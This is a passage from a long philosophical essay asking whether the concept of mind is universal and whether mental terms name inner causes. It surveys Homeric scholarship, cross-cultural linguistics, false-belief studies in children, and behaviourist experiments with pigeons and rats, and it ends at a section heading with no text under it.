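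Kocsis and Pete (2022), in *The Sellarsian Fate of Mental Fictionalism*, argue that fictionalists have to preserve the explanatory role of folk psychology, but that if they commit to it too strongly they end up close to realism or eliminativism. Toon's treatment of causes shows how this could happen. He says that if angry clouds caused Ruth to fetch her umbrella, then the clouds were in some state S that made it appropriate to call them angry, and S caused her to fetch it. In the same way, John is in some state S that makes it right to pretend he has an inner note, and S caused him to look for the watering can. If S is only a pattern in what John does, Toon faces the same difficulty about causes as other pattern views, because John's search is part of the pattern that is supposed to cause it. If S is an inner state that produces the whole pattern, Lewis would say that S is the belief that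 the plant needs water, because he defined a belief as whatever state plays that causal role. Toon would then have to accept that John's belief is an inner cause, though he could still deny that S is anything like a sentence in a notebook.

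## Is the concept of mind universal? Evidence from history, languages and children

Skinner said that the Greeks invented the mind, and Toon says that nobody can avoid telling the story of an inner world. Both claims are partly about how people in other times and places have thought, so historians, linguists and psychologists can test them. The results could differ for the idea of the mind as an inner place, for attitudes and for felt states.

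### Snell's Homer

The *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* are the oldest surviving works of Greek literature, so a search for Greeks who had not yet thought of the mind has to start with them. The German classicist Bruno Snell (1896–1986) made the best-known case that Homer's Greeks had not, in a 1946 book published in English as *The Discovery of the Mind*. Homer has no single word for the mind. *"Minds" in "Homer"* (Dedović, 2021) counts eight words in the two poems that a translator might render as mind, heart or spirit. Four of them matter most here, and Gough, drawing on the British philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, explains them roughly as follows.

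| Word | Rough sense in Homer |
|---|---|
| *thumos* | spirit, which moves a person to act |
| *phrenes* | the lungs or midriff, where people have thoughts full of emotion |
| *noos* | insight or intuition |
| *psyche* | what survives a person's death, with no obvious part in thinking or acting |

Snell found no word in Homer for the living body either. The later Greek word for body, *soma*, means a corpse in Homer, who refers to the living body as limbs or skin. Snell concluded that Homer's people thought of themselves as collections of parts and did not yet regard themselves as the source of their own decisions. On his reading, a hero acts because one of his parts has stirred him or a god has intervened.

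If Snell was right, the Greeks formed the concept of mind between Homer and Plato, roughly the period Skinner's account requires. But Snell called this a discovery, so he and Skinner could have agreed about the date and still disagreed about whether the Greeks had found anything.

### Deciding without a word for it

In *Shame and Necessity*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (1993) replied that Snell's conclusion must surprise anyone who has read Homer but not the scholars. Homer's characters constantly wonder what to do, reach a conclusion and act on it. In one battle, the Trojan Deiphobos wonders whether to attack an enemy alone or go back for a companion. It seems better to him to fetch Aineias, so he does.

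The gods do not intervene in this decision, or in many others. When they do intervene, they often give someone a reason to act. Achilles is wondering whether to kill Agamemnon when Athene seizes him by the hair and asks him to hold back. He answers that it will be better to obey, because the gods listen to those who obey them. He still makes a decision, but for a reason he did not have a moment earlier. Williams also points out that Homer's gods ponder and decide in the same words as mortals, with no other god to prompt them. A poet without a concept of deciding for oneself could not have described them that way.

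Williams thought that some of the divine interventions fill a gap that people still notice in explanations of why someone acted when they did. Odysseus says that the nymph Calypso let him go either because Zeus had sent a message or because her own mind had turned. She already had reasons to release him, since she could see how unhappy he was, but those reasons don't explain why she released him when she did. Similarly, we can often list a friend's reasons for leaving a job without being able to say why she left in March.

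Snell's claim about parts is no stronger. Near the end of the *Iliad*, Priam goes to recover the body of his son Hector and asks whether Achilles has already cut it up and thrown it to the dogs. He wants Hector whole, as he was when he was alive. According to Williams, Snell overlooked the most obvious unity, the living person. People in Homer think and feel *with* their *thumos*, and neither the person nor the *thumos* can think without the other. Words like *thumos* seem to name fragments only to a reader who expects to find a soul and notices that it is missing.

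Finkelberg (2012), in *E.R. Dodds and the Irrational*, adds that Homer's people can restrain their *thumos* but not a god, so they did not regard the *thumos* as an outside force. In a review for Times Higher Education, she points out that the one who does the restraining is always "I". She also wonders what a scholar would conclude about us if they took literally everything we say about our hearts and guts.

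Speakers can also understand something well without having a word for it. Homer has no noun for intention and no verb that directly matches "intend". But in the *Odyssey*, Telemachus leaves a storeroom door open, and his enemies get weapons from it. He admits it was his fault, and nobody supposes he meant to arm them. Finkelberg finds a similar contrast between two kinds of wrongdoing. Agamemnon says the gods put a fit of folly in his mind when he took Achilles' prize, whereas Aegisthus murdered a man after Hermes had warned him what would follow. Homer treats Aegisthus as fully responsible because he knew what he was doing.

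Williams is surely right about decisions, beliefs and desires, and Finkelberg reports that classicists no longer regard Snell's book as valid. Yet Williams agrees with Snell that Homer had no division between soul and body. Williams also points out that if a poem describes a man making up his mind, its audience must have understood what that is, but they may have had the idea of an inner place even if the poem never mentions one. Homer therefore gives strong evidence that early Greeks had concepts of wanting and deciding, but only weak evidence that they lacked the idea of mind as an inner place.

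### Jaynes and the invention of consciousness

The American psychologist Julian Jaynes (1920–97) went much further than Snell. In *The Mind of the Iliad*, a chapter of *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976), he wrote that there is "in general no consciousness in the Iliad". He believed that people in early civilisations did not plan or reflect, but obeyed hallucinated voices that they took for gods. He thought consciousness began in Mesopotamia around 1300 BC and either reached Greece or began again there about six centuries later.

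Jaynes knew that Homer's heroes seem to hesitate, but he argued that the verb translated as "ponder" really means to be in two parts about something, and that the conflict is between two actions, not two thoughts. But Deiphobos settles his conflict by taking the course that seems better to him, and that is deciding, whatever the verb originally meant.

The American philosopher Ned Block reviewed Jaynes's book for the Boston Globe in *Was Man Really Unconscious for Centuries?* (1977). Jaynes usually used "consciousness" to mean the ability to think, plan, hope, deceive and so on, and Block answered that even chimpanzees have it. One chimpanzee could not reach a banana with either of two sticks, gave up, then suddenly joined the sticks and got it. Others have filled their mouths with water and coaxed a keeper they disliked to come within spitting range. Block argued that even if Odysseus hallucinated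 a voice telling him to build a hollow horse and fill it with soldiers, the voice was his own, so he still planned a deception, if in an odd way.

Block thought that Jaynes had confused people's thought processes with their theories about those processes. The ancients may have thought much as we do and wrongly believed that gods were giving the orders. But he conceded that people's theories of thought influence how they think, and that those who believed themselves to be tools of the gods may have been less introspective as a result.

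In *Julian Jaynes's Software Archeology*, Dennett reports a later version of the objection, from 1981. Block argued that consciousness existed before anyone had a concept of it, just as gravity existed before Newton had a concept of gravity. Dennett replied that some things cannot exist before their concepts do. There was no baseball before people had the concept of baseball. Lions do nothing wrong when they kill antelopes, because right and wrong exist only among creatures with certain concepts. He took Jaynes to be making the same kind of claim about consciousness. He was happy to discard much of the rest of Jaynes's theory, including the hallucinations.

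This is a good answer to the charge that Jaynes made a simple blunder, and Sleutels, in *Greek Zombies*, also argues that critics have dismissed Jaynes too easily. But it shows only that consciousness *could* be like baseball. Thinking of one's own thoughts as thoughts may well require a concept of thought, but planning an ambush or having toothache does not. Dennett also has to suppose that people had concepts before they were conscious, as he says a bee has a concept of a flower. So even on his account, people could recognise things and respond to them before they acquired a way of reflecting on themselves.

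### One inner place for everything

In his history of the mind, Gough keeps what is right in Snell's account and avoids its main mistake. He agrees with Williams that Homer's people have beliefs, wants and pains, but he thinks they lack a single inner space that contains all of these and nothing else. In his view, people nearly everywhere have talked about wanting and believing for as long as we have records, while the idea of the mind as an inner place belongs mainly to western Europe since about 1640. He builds on work by Wilkes and on Rorty's history of the idea in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979).

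Aristotle provides better evidence than Homer, because he set out his classification explicitly. He used *psyche* for all the capacities that distinguish living things from lifeless ones. In human beings these include digestion, growth and movement along with perception, desire and thought. Wilkes admired the way these capacities depend on one another. A greyhound, for example, chases hares for food and needs food to have the energy to chase them. Aristotle wrote at length about thought and desire, but he had no category that included them and excluded digestion.

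Descartes split these capacities in two. He assigned nourishment and growth to the body, and kept the word "mind" for the part of us that thinks. He then had to decide where perception belonged. A dreamer can be wrong about whether he is seeing a light, so Descartes seemed unable to be certain that he was seeing. He answered that it at least *seems* to him that he sees a light, and that this seeming is a kind of thinking. Wilkes objected that the same reasoning would make walking a mental process, since a dreamer can also be sure that he seems to be walking.

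Rorty and Wilkes thought that Descartes made these moves because he wanted a foundation for knowledge that no sceptic could attack. Gough doubts that this explains why anyone else adopted the idea, since most people in seventeenth-century Europe neither read philosophy nor worried about scepticism. Experimental science was beginning to explain nature, including animals and the human body, as a mechanism. Gough suggests that many people adopted Descartes's idea of the mind because they wanted to have something that science could not explain this way, that set them apart from animals and that would survive their deaths. Ryle had also traced the idea to the new mechanics, but he blamed Descartes more than Gough does.

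The seventeenth-century date is less secure than the contrast with Aristotle. Wilkes argued that the idea was new because "conscious of" first appeared in English in its present senses around 1620, "consciousness" in 1678 and "self-consciousness" in 1690. Snell made the same kind of inference about Homer, and it failed. Images of an inner place are also much older than Descartes. Gough himself mentions *The Interior Castle*, which St Teresa of Ávila wrote in 1577, and around the year 400 St Augustine described the fields and great palaces of his memory, where he went to look for things. The seventeenth century may have introduced the more specific claim that one such place contains all of a person's mental states and nothing else.

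Even modern English speakers do not stick to the picture of a single inner world. They talk of gut feelings, sinking hearts and itchy feet, and they say that a man carries his past inside him. Gough takes this as evidence against Toon, because people who can describe one another in so many ways do not depend on that picture. Toon could reply that he meant only that people cannot avoid some such metaphor, and that he expects it to vary between societies. But if *any* talk of inner things counts, the claim that people cannot avoid it is much less interesting.

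Gough would like people to stop using the words "mind" and "mental", while continuing to talk about beliefs, desires and pains. He alleges that the concept does harm in several ways:

- People think that someone with a mental illness could control it, or that it is "all in the mind" and so not a proper illness.
- The theory that autistic people lack a "theory of mind" has encouraged the false belief that they are loners without empathy.
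- Courts give too much weight to evidence about a defendant's brain.
- The picture of each person as shut up in a private space makes it easy to neglect how much our wellbeing depends on others.

Gough accepts that an idea with a bad origin may still be useful, and says he lacks the room to argue for the harms in full. The harms are plausible, but most seem to come from dividing a person into two parts, which people can do without the word "mind". Someone who believes depression is a failure of will can just as easily contrast the will with the body. Gough notes that many people now give the brain the role that Descartes gave the soul. He offers no comparison showing that societies without the word treat the sick or disabled any better.

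### Words for thinking and wanting

Modern languages give some support to Gough's contrast. Wilkes found that Croatians who spoke fluent English disagreed about whether *duh* or *um*, which have very different meanings, was the better translation of "mind". The American psychologist Angeline Lillard collected many such cases in a 1997 review of anthropologists' reports on how other peoples view mind and behaviour. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, for example, the nearest concept to "mind" also covers fertility, health and social relations. Lillard concluded that what psychologists treat as everybody's folk psychology is partly that of educated Europeans and Americans. However, the anthropologists she relied on had not asked people the same questions, so their reports are hard to compare.

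The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has compared languages more systematically. She looks for meanings so basic that nobody can explain them in simpler words, and checks whether languages from unrelated families can all express them. Her list of about 65 such meanings includes "think", "know", "want", "feel", "see" and "hear", but not "mind". Annemarie Kalis writes in *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)* (2025) that the notions of belief and intention are clearly not universal either.

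The importance of lacking a word for "belief" is easy to overstate. A speaker whose language has words for thinking and knowing can say that Mary thinks it will rain and does not know that the forecast has changed. That is enough to predict that she will take her umbrella. Such a speaker may lack only a verb with the exact meaning of the English one. Kalis describes a study in which the linguist Anna Gladkova compared "believe that" with the nearest Russian verb, *sčitat'*. Someone who believes something in the English sense is supposed to be willing to argue for it and listen to objections. The Russian verb does not suggest this, but it does suggest that the person has taken some time to form the opinion. This difference gives no reason to doubt that Russians have ordinary expectations, such as that it will rain.

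Wierzbicka's result depends on some difficult judgements. In many languages, the same word can be translated as "think" and also as "say" or "hear". She usually treats such a word as having two meanings, one of them universal. A sceptic could say that it has a single meaning, which English splits between two words. Her case is strongest where the grammar or the context separates the two uses, and weaker where only the translator separates them.

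In 1973 the British anthropologist Rodney Needham argued that belief has no bodily signs or distinctive feeling, and that other languages often have no good equivalent for the word. He concluded that the concept was a cultural artefact and could tell us nothing about human nature. But knowing the way home has no distinctive feeling either, and people everywhere seem to know theirs. Kalis reports that recent anthropologists partly agree with Needham. They think earlier fieldworkers projected a philosopher's notion of belief, as a representation inside the head, onto people who may not have had it. But they also think an anthropologist can hardly avoid ascribing beliefs in some minimal sense.

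### The heart in early China, and beetles in five countries

In a 2011 study, the sinologist Edward Slingerland and the psychologist Maciek Chudek tested some scholars' claim that the early Chinese were "holists" who drew no line between mind and body. They searched the surviving Chinese texts from before 221 BC for passages that mention *xin* (the heart) or other organs, and had readers classify a sample of about 600. The heart was the only organ the texts regularly contrasted with the body. The later texts linked it less with emotion and more with planning and reasoning. Slingerland concluded that the early Chinese did distinguish mind from body, though less sharply than Descartes did.

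In a 2019 book he added that they used the metaphor of a container, which he thinks all peoples share. Gough accepts the evidence but denies that it shows a concept of the mind as an inner place. The container in these texts is the whole person, whose boundary is the skin. Some of them also speak of a "heart within the heart" that holds a person's most private and important states. This sounds more like a ranking of states by privacy than a description of one place that holds them all. The corpus study also supports Gough's view, since an organ that gradually lost its connection with emotion cannot have been the place for every mental state.

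In a 2021 study, Kara Weisman and colleagues interviewed 711 adults and 693 children aged six to twelve in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. They asked simple questions about humans, animals and other things, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. Then they looked at which answers went together. If people who say that a beetle can remember also tend to say that it can think, whatever they say about its hunger, they are treating remembering and thinking as the same kind of ability.

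Children and adults in all five countries grouped abilities such as thinking and remembering together, and put bodily sensations such as hunger in another group. In some places people grouped emotional and social abilities with the body, in others with thinking, and elsewhere in a third group. The researchers chose the list of abilities, so the results show how people sort the items they are given, not which ones they would mention unprompted. The agreement is still impressive because the five societies differ so much in language and religion.

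Weisman's participants separated thinking from bodily feeling. Descartes, by contrast, counted feeling heat as a kind of thinking, and the idea of mind as an inner place puts hunger pangs and arithmetic together. So a division between thinking and bodily feeling may be common to all peoples, but it differs from the idea of one private place that contains both.

### Peoples who say little about inner states

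People can have words for thinking and wanting without using them to explain behaviour. Kalis describes fieldwork by the anthropologist Matthew Carey among communities in the Moroccan High Atlas. People there generally explain what someone has done by pointing to other things he has done or to how he looks. They might say only that he is unshaven, for example. Anthropologists call this reluctance to say what others think or intend the *opacity of mind*, and they have found it in several other societies, especially in the Pacific.

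Carey rejects the interpretation that these people have no idea of an inner life. He argues that nobody can understand even simple sentences without in some way taking the speaker to mean something by them. People also have other reasons for keeping quiet about inner lives. Lawrence Rosen, who edited a 1995 collection on the subject, observed that some communities under political oppression speak of inner selves only among themselves. Others protect their culture from hostile powers by behaving in front of outsiders as though they had no inner lives.

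Kalis concludes, more cautiously, that explaining people by their inner states is one practice among many. This counts against philosophers who assume that people everywhere explain behaviour as Mary's neighbour does, by what someone believes and wants. But it does not show that a Moroccan villager would fail to understand why Mary fetches an umbrella when the sky is black.

Local habits of speech may nevertheless affect how soon children learn to reason about what others think. In Samoa, for example, adults are reluctant to speculate about other people's thoughts. In 2013 Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble reported that most Samoan children did not pass a standard test of understanding false beliefs until they were about eight, and that some older children still failed it. European and American children usually pass at four or five.

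### What children understand about false beliefs

The Austrian psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first version of that test in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard, and while he is out playing, his mother moves it to a different one. When Maxi comes back for the chocolate, the experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look. To answer correctly, the child has to predict what Maxi will do from a belief of his that the child knows is false. None of the three-year-olds got it right consistently, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

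Henry Wellman and colleagues combined the results of 178 studies of this kind in 2001. At two and a half, children answered wrongly about 80 per cent of the time, which is much worse than guessing and means they were confidently pointing to where the object really was. Half the answers were right at three years and eight months, and about three-quarters a year later. In 2008 David Liu and colleagues compared results from more than 3,000 children in mainland China and Hong Kong with those from North America. Children in all these places followed the same path, but the age at which they reached a given point differed by two years or more from place to place.

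In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that much younger children might understand false beliefs when tested without questions. They showed 15-month-old infants a woman who put a toy slice of watermelon in a green box. The toy then moved to a yellow box while she could not see it. Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them, and they looked longer when the woman reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, than when she reached into the green one. The result reversed if she had watched the toy move. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants expected her to act on what she believed.

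Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested simpler explanations. The infants had seen the woman, the toy and the green box together, so a new combination may have held their attention longer. Or they may have followed the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. On a pattern view, however, looking for things where one last saw them is part of believing, so an infant who expects people to do this has begun to notice the pattern, even if she has no concept of belief.

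It is now in doubt whether infants reliably expect people to act on false beliefs. Much of the other evidence came from experiments that tracked where young children looked just before someone acted. In the best-known of these, from 2007, 17 out of 20 two-year-olds looked first towards the place where a person with a false belief ought to search. Dora Kampis and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, repeated the experiment in two laboratories with 160 children and published the results in 2021. Only about half the children looked towards the right place, even when the person had no false belief. Because the children were barely predicting the person's actions at all, the method could not show whether they understood beliefs. Onishi and Baillargeon measured something different, so this failure does not refute their work, but it removes one of the main findings that had supported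 their interpretation.

Deaf people in Nicaragua provide a rare test of what language contributes to understanding minds. Until the late 1970s most deaf Nicaraguans grew up apart from one another, with only home-made gestures. When special schools opened in the capital, the pupils began to create a sign language, and each new group of children made it richer. In a study published in 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested whether some of its users understood false beliefs, using a task that required very little language. The oldest signers, by then adults, had learned the language in its earliest form. They used few signs for mental states and generally failed the task, although younger signers passed it. Over the next two years some of the older signers learned more of these signs, and their understanding of false beliefs improved.

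The study was small, but a lack of social experience can't easily explain the result. The older signers had jobs and friends and had lived among other people for longer than the teenagers who did better. They seem instead to have lacked words to describe thinking and people to use those words with.

### Learning to read minds

The British psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children learn to read minds much as they learn to read print. She and the neuroscientist Chris Frith made the comparison in 2014, and she developed it in her book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). In their account, infants are born with, or quickly form, accurate expectations about how people will behave. They learn to think about beliefs later, through conversation with people who already can.

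Many psychologists had been persuaded that evolution equipped us with this ability directly, because it appears in nearly every society, certain areas of the brain seem to specialise in it, and difficulties with it can run in families. Heyes and Frith point out that the same is true, or nearly true, of reading. Skilled readers have an area of the brain that responds especially to written words, and dyslexia is partly genetic. Yet people have been writing for only about five thousand years, and most people could not read until recently, so evolution cannot have produced a special faculty for reading. Each reader's brain must have adapted general abilities to the task as they learned.

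Other evidence fits the comparison. Ruffman and colleagues followed mothers and children for a year and found that the more a mother talked about what people think and feel, the better her child later did on false-belief tasks. A child's early scores did not predict how much the mother later talked this way. In 2005 Claire Hughes and colleagues tested 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins and found that differences in the children's environments explained most of the variation in their performance. If genes had explained most of it, identical twins should have been much more alike than other twins.

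Heyes still has to explain how a child could learn a word like "think" from other people, who cannot point to a thought. Skinner raised the same problem about "toothache". Part of the answer may be that people use the word in situations the child can observe. A father looks for his glasses in the kitchen while they are on his head, and someone says, "He thinks he left them by the sink." The child can see that his search makes no sense given where the glasses are. The child's expectations from infancy about where people look for things would give her something to attach the word to. If Onishi and Baillargeon are right, she starts with rather more than Heyes allows and needs less teaching.

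A skill that has to be taught can still be about something real. Medical students have to learn to see a fracture on an X-ray, and at first most of them see only grey smudges, but the fracture was there before anyone taught them. Teaching does not guarantee that a skill is about something real, since palm reading is also taught. Reading X-rays is different because an operation can show that a student's judgement was wrong, and trained students make fewer such mistakes than untrained ones. Children's predictions about what people will do can be checked in the same way. Children who have learned about false beliefs correctly predict that Maxi will go to the empty cupboard, whereas three-year-olds wrongly predict the opposite.

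The comparison with reading print is misleading in one way, because people made writing to be read, whereas nobody made Maxi's false belief for that purpose. A three-year-old who fails the test would herself go to the wrong cupboard if someone moved her chocolate while she was out, and so presumably would a Nicaraguan signer who had no sign for "think". Both can be mistaken about where things are without being able to say, or even understand, that anyone is mistaken.

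Davidson argued that nobody can have a belief without having the concept of belief, because a believer has to grasp that she might be wrong. That seems to imply that most three-year-olds have no beliefs, although they ask for juice and go to the fridge to get it. It is more reasonable to say that they believe the juice is in the fridge but cannot yet think about that belief.

Acquiring the concept of mind does change people, and Block conceded that theories of thought influence thinking. In 2015 Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues worked with three-year-olds in China who did not lie in a hiding game, even though lying would have won them a treat. Some of the children then had several lessons about what other people know and believe, while the rest had lessons on an unrelated subject. Most of those who had learned about beliefs started to lie to the experimenter, and were still lying a month later.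 They had wanted the treat from the beginning, and now they knew how to get it by giving someone else a false belief.

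## Do mental terms name inner causes? Evidence from experiments

Children who have learned about false beliefs correctly predict that Maxi will go to the empty cupboard. Their prediction would be just as good if his belief were only a pattern in his behaviour, so it doesn't show that a state inside him causes him to go there. Skinner thought psychologists could explain such behaviour without inner causes, and in some of his last experiments he tried to show this with pigeons.

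### Pigeons that asked and answered

In 1978 the American psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported that two chimpanzees had used symbols to tell each other about hidden food. Skinner and two Harvard colleagues, Robert Epstein and Robert Lanza, thought the report relied too much on the animals' supposed intentions and knowledge, and set out to get the same performance from pigeons.

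Epstein, Lanza and Skinner (1980, *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)*) trained two birds, Jack and Jill, separately for five weeks. Jill learned to push her head through a curtain, look at a red, green or yellow light that Jack could not see, and peck a key marked R, G or Y. Jack learned to peck a key marked "WHAT COLOR?" and wait for a letter to light up. He then pecked a "THANK YOU" key, which gave Jill grain, and finally the key whose colour matched the letter, which gave him grain.

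The first time the birds worked together, they got more than half the trials right. Guessing would have given about 11 per cent, since each bird had a one in three chance of choosing correctly. After five days of living together they were right more than 90 per cent of the time. When the experimenters covered the letters, Jack chose the right colour in only 30 per cent of 135 trials, which is about chance, so the letters must have carried the information.

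Most of the paper describes this as a natural conversation, but the ending describes it as a chain of reinforced acts. Jack pecked the question key because a letter had reliably followed, and he pecked the colour because pecking it after that letter had produced food. The paper adds that a similar account fits the chimpanzees and comparable human language.

The next experiment concerned self-awareness. The American psychologist Gordon Gallup had found that chimpanzees used a mirror to find marks on their faces, and he credited them with a self-concept, which he thought only humans and great apes had. In *On Pigeons and People*, Epstein (1981) reports that he, Lanza and Skinner taught pigeons two separate skills in 10 to 15 hours. The birds learned to peck blue dots stuck to parts of their bodies that they could see. They also learned to face a mirror, notice a blue dot flashing on the wall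 behind them, and turn to peck the spot where it had flashed. During this training, they never saw a mirror while they had a dot on their bodies.

For the test, each bird wore a dot on its breast and a bib that covered the dot whenever it lowered its head. None of the three birds pecked at the dot while the mirror was covered. When the mirror was uncovered, they started pecking at the part of the bib over the dot within seconds, and one continued for more than six minutes without receiving any food. Some other laboratories failed to repeat the result, but Uchino and Watanabe succeeded in *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited* (2014). According to Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness?* (2014), most scientists, including the two who repeated it, play down its importance.

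These experiments show that an animal can pass Gallup's test by combining two trained skills, so passing doesn't prove that it has a concept of itself. It is much harder to show that chimpanzees and people pass the way the pigeons did. A pocket calculator and a child counting on her fingers both find that 7 and 5 make 12, but by different means. Epstein thought a simulation was more plausible if the animals were alike, their behaviour matched closely, and people really had the experiences the pigeons had been given. But he conceded in *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons* (1982) that a history that produces human-like behaviour in pigeons need not be what produces it in humans.

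Epstein argued that children and chimpanzees need no training with dots because they are so sensitive to the consequences of what they do that they learn how mirrors work by themselves. But Gallup had also kept a macaque with a mirror for 2,400 hours without any sign of success. Epstein suggested that macaques move too fast to discover how a mirror works, which is hard to believe after 2,400 hours. If the same experience teaches a chimpanzee and not a macaque, part of the explanation is a difference between the animals themselves.

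Jill's performance also depends on something inside her, because she pecks the right letter after pulling her head out of the curtain, when she can no longer see the light. In a follow-up study, Epstein and Skinner taught each bird both roles and then left it alone with both sets of keys. The birds began to peck the letter for the hidden colour, though nothing required it, and to look back at the lit letter before choosing. They stopped when the experimenters removed the curtain, and started again when the curtain returned or a delay made the task harder. Epstein compared the letters to memoranda. The birds could do without these notes when the task was easy but used them when it was hard, so they seem to have some limited way of keeping track of the colour by themselves.

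Epstein denied that this requires an inner record. He wrote that looking at a photograph changes a man, but that the change need not correspond to the photograph and might consist of a slight effect on every neuron in his brain. He was right that the record need not look like a picture or have its own location in the brain. But Jill pecks R after red and Y after yellow, so the two colours must change her in different ways. Her state therefore carries information about the colour, whatever form that information takes.

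### Rats that learned without food

The American psychologist Edward Tolman (1886–1959) had argued for something similar long before. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze of 14 junctions once a day and counted their wrong turns. One group always found food at the end and steadily improved. A second never found any and improved only a little. A third found none for ten days and did no better than the second, but on the eleventh day it found food. The next day these rats made about as few mistakes as those fed from the start. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

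The result rules out the simple theory that a rat learns a maze only because food strengthens the turns that led to it. On that theory, one meal after a run full of mistakes should have strengthened the wrong turns as well as the right ones. A behaviourist can reply that the rats had other rewards. *Tell me why*, an article on memory, notes that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward, which would explain why the unfed rats improved at all. But if this small reward had already taught the third group the route, then, as Tolman argued, those rats had learned far more than their running showed.

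Something less than a map could explain what they had learned. Suppose a rat stores, for each place *s*, a number *M*(*s*, *g*) that records how often it usually goes on to visit each place *g*, with a visit counting half as much for every extra step it takes to get there. This is a *successor representation*. If *R*(*g*) is the value of what the rat finds at *g*, the value of being at *s* is

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *g*) × *R*(*g*), added up over all places *g*.

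At a junction, the left passage might lead to the end of the maze and the right one into a blind alley. A rat in the left passage is one step from the end, so *M* is 0.5. A rat in the blind alley has to return to the junction and, if it turns at random, may enter the alley again, so *M* is only about 0.07. While the end is empty, both passages are worth nothing and the rat has no reason to prefer either. Once it finds food worth 10 at the end, the left passage is worth 5 and the right one about 0.7. The rat's behaviour can therefore improve at once, even though it has no map of the maze and knows only which places usually follow which.

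If rats learn in this way, what they learn should depend on how they moved around before there was any food. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* cites an old experiment that suggests it does. Before the main task, Karn and Munn let some groups of rats explore the maze and only got others used to confinement, and found that this made a significant difference to how they later learned. A behaviourist may welcome a theory that stays so close to the animal's history, though the theory still posits an inner record of places.

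The evidence for a full map is weaker than textbooks suggest. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues taught rats a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and offered 18 new paths that fanned out from the same spot. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36 per cent) took the one leading towards the food, compared with about 8 per cent if they had chosen at random among the 12 paths the experimenters counted. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 such experiments, including the original, and found that animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of them. They more often chose a path next to the old route. In two of the later studies, the people tested who took the shortcut were steering by something they could see.

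Tolman may not have meant the maps literally. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman remained a behaviourist, used "map" as a metaphor, and later called his theoretical concepts "merely an aid to thinking". *Ambivalent Tolman* also finds it anachronistic to read his early work as cognitive psychology, but notes that he invited the reading, for instance by writing that a superior animal might go through "a whole chain of successive representations".

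### A behaviourist with inner states

The psychologist John Staddon, who did his graduate research in Harvard's pigeon laboratory, thinks behaviourists should accept inner states. In *Behaviorism*, Staddon (1999) argues that psychology cannot manage with only stimuli and responses. But he complains that psychologists have become too fond of talking about mental life, and he wants a theory that describes behaviour as economically as possible.

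By Staddon's definition, two histories leave an animal in the same inner state if it will behave the same way after either, whatever happens to it next. In symbols, histories *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equivalent if *B*(*h*₁, *f*) = *B*(*h*₂, *f*) for every possible future *f*, where *B* is the resulting behaviour. Fodor's drinks machine, for example, is in the same state whenever it holds one coin towards the next drink, whether it has sold three drinks before or three thousand, so a theorist predicting its behaviour needs to know about the coin but not the earlier sales.

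Experiments on small worms show why such states are useful in a theory. If someone taps their dish repeatedly, the worms gradually stop backing away. Catharine Rankin and Bill Broster reported in 1992 that worms tapped every ten seconds came to respond less than worms tapped once a minute, but recovered sooner. If the response depended on a single quantity, such as tolerance, the worms with the most of it should have taken longest to recover. Staddon and Jennifer Higa showed that a model with several such quantities, arranged in a chain and fading at different speeds, behaves as the worms do. Nobody can observe these quantities directly, but Skinner had once allowed something similar when he described an unperformed response with a certain probability as "a scientific construct".

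Staddon remains a behaviourist because his states are not about anything. On his definition, two people who both expect rain are in different states if one of them is hungry, because they will behave differently when someone offers them a sandwich. A realist might like to call Mary's state after hearing the forecast her belief that it will rain, but the belief could only be one component of that state, and the definition does not say how to divide a state into components.

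### Turning shapes in the head

Some experiments suggest what an inner process is like as well as showing that there is one. In 1971 the American psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight people 1,600 pairs of drawings of objects made from ten cubes. Each person had to decide whether the two drawings showed the same object from different angles or an object and its mirror image. When the objects were the same, the time people took rose in a straight line with the angle between them. It was roughly

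*t* = 1 + *θ*/60,

where *t* is in seconds and *θ* in degrees. A difference of 60 degrees took about two seconds and one of 180 degrees about four. It made no difference whether the object turned like a clock hand or like a revolving door, so people were not just rotating the flat drawing. They said they had imagined one object turning until it matched the other.

In 1976 Lynn Cooper tested whether an imagined shape passes through the intermediate angles as it turns. She first measured how fast each person could mentally rotate a shape. Then she asked them to imagine a shape turning and interrupted them with a test shape. They answered fastest when the test shape was at the angle the imagined shape should have reached by then.

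These results rule out the idea that people respond directly to features of the drawings that are equally easy to spot at any angle, although the task can be done that way. Valerie Hollard and Juan Delius reported in 1982 that pigeons could learn to tell shapes from their mirror images, and that they took no longer when the shapes were rotated, whereas people did. The steady increase in human times therefore results from how humans do the task, and an account of how pigeons do it would not explain the increase.

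Skinner would have said that people learn to turn objects in their hands and watch them, and can later do some of the same seeing without the object. This fits the response times well, because doing something privately may take as long as doing it openly. But he would then be describing a hidden process that passes through a series of orientations in order, which is most of what Shepard claimed. They would still disagree about whether anything inside the person represents the shape.

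Reaction times cannot show what form a mental representation takes. Epstein quotes the psychologist John Anderson's argument that a theory of picture-like images and a theory of sentence-like descriptions can be adjusted to predict exactly the same behaviour. For example, a theorist who favours descriptions can explain why larger turns take longer by saying that the description must be updated for each small turn. This is a good reason not to conclude that there are pictures in the head. It does not support Epstein's separate claim that nothing need be stored at all, because Anderson was comparing two kinds of representation.

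### Rats that moved an object by brain activity alone

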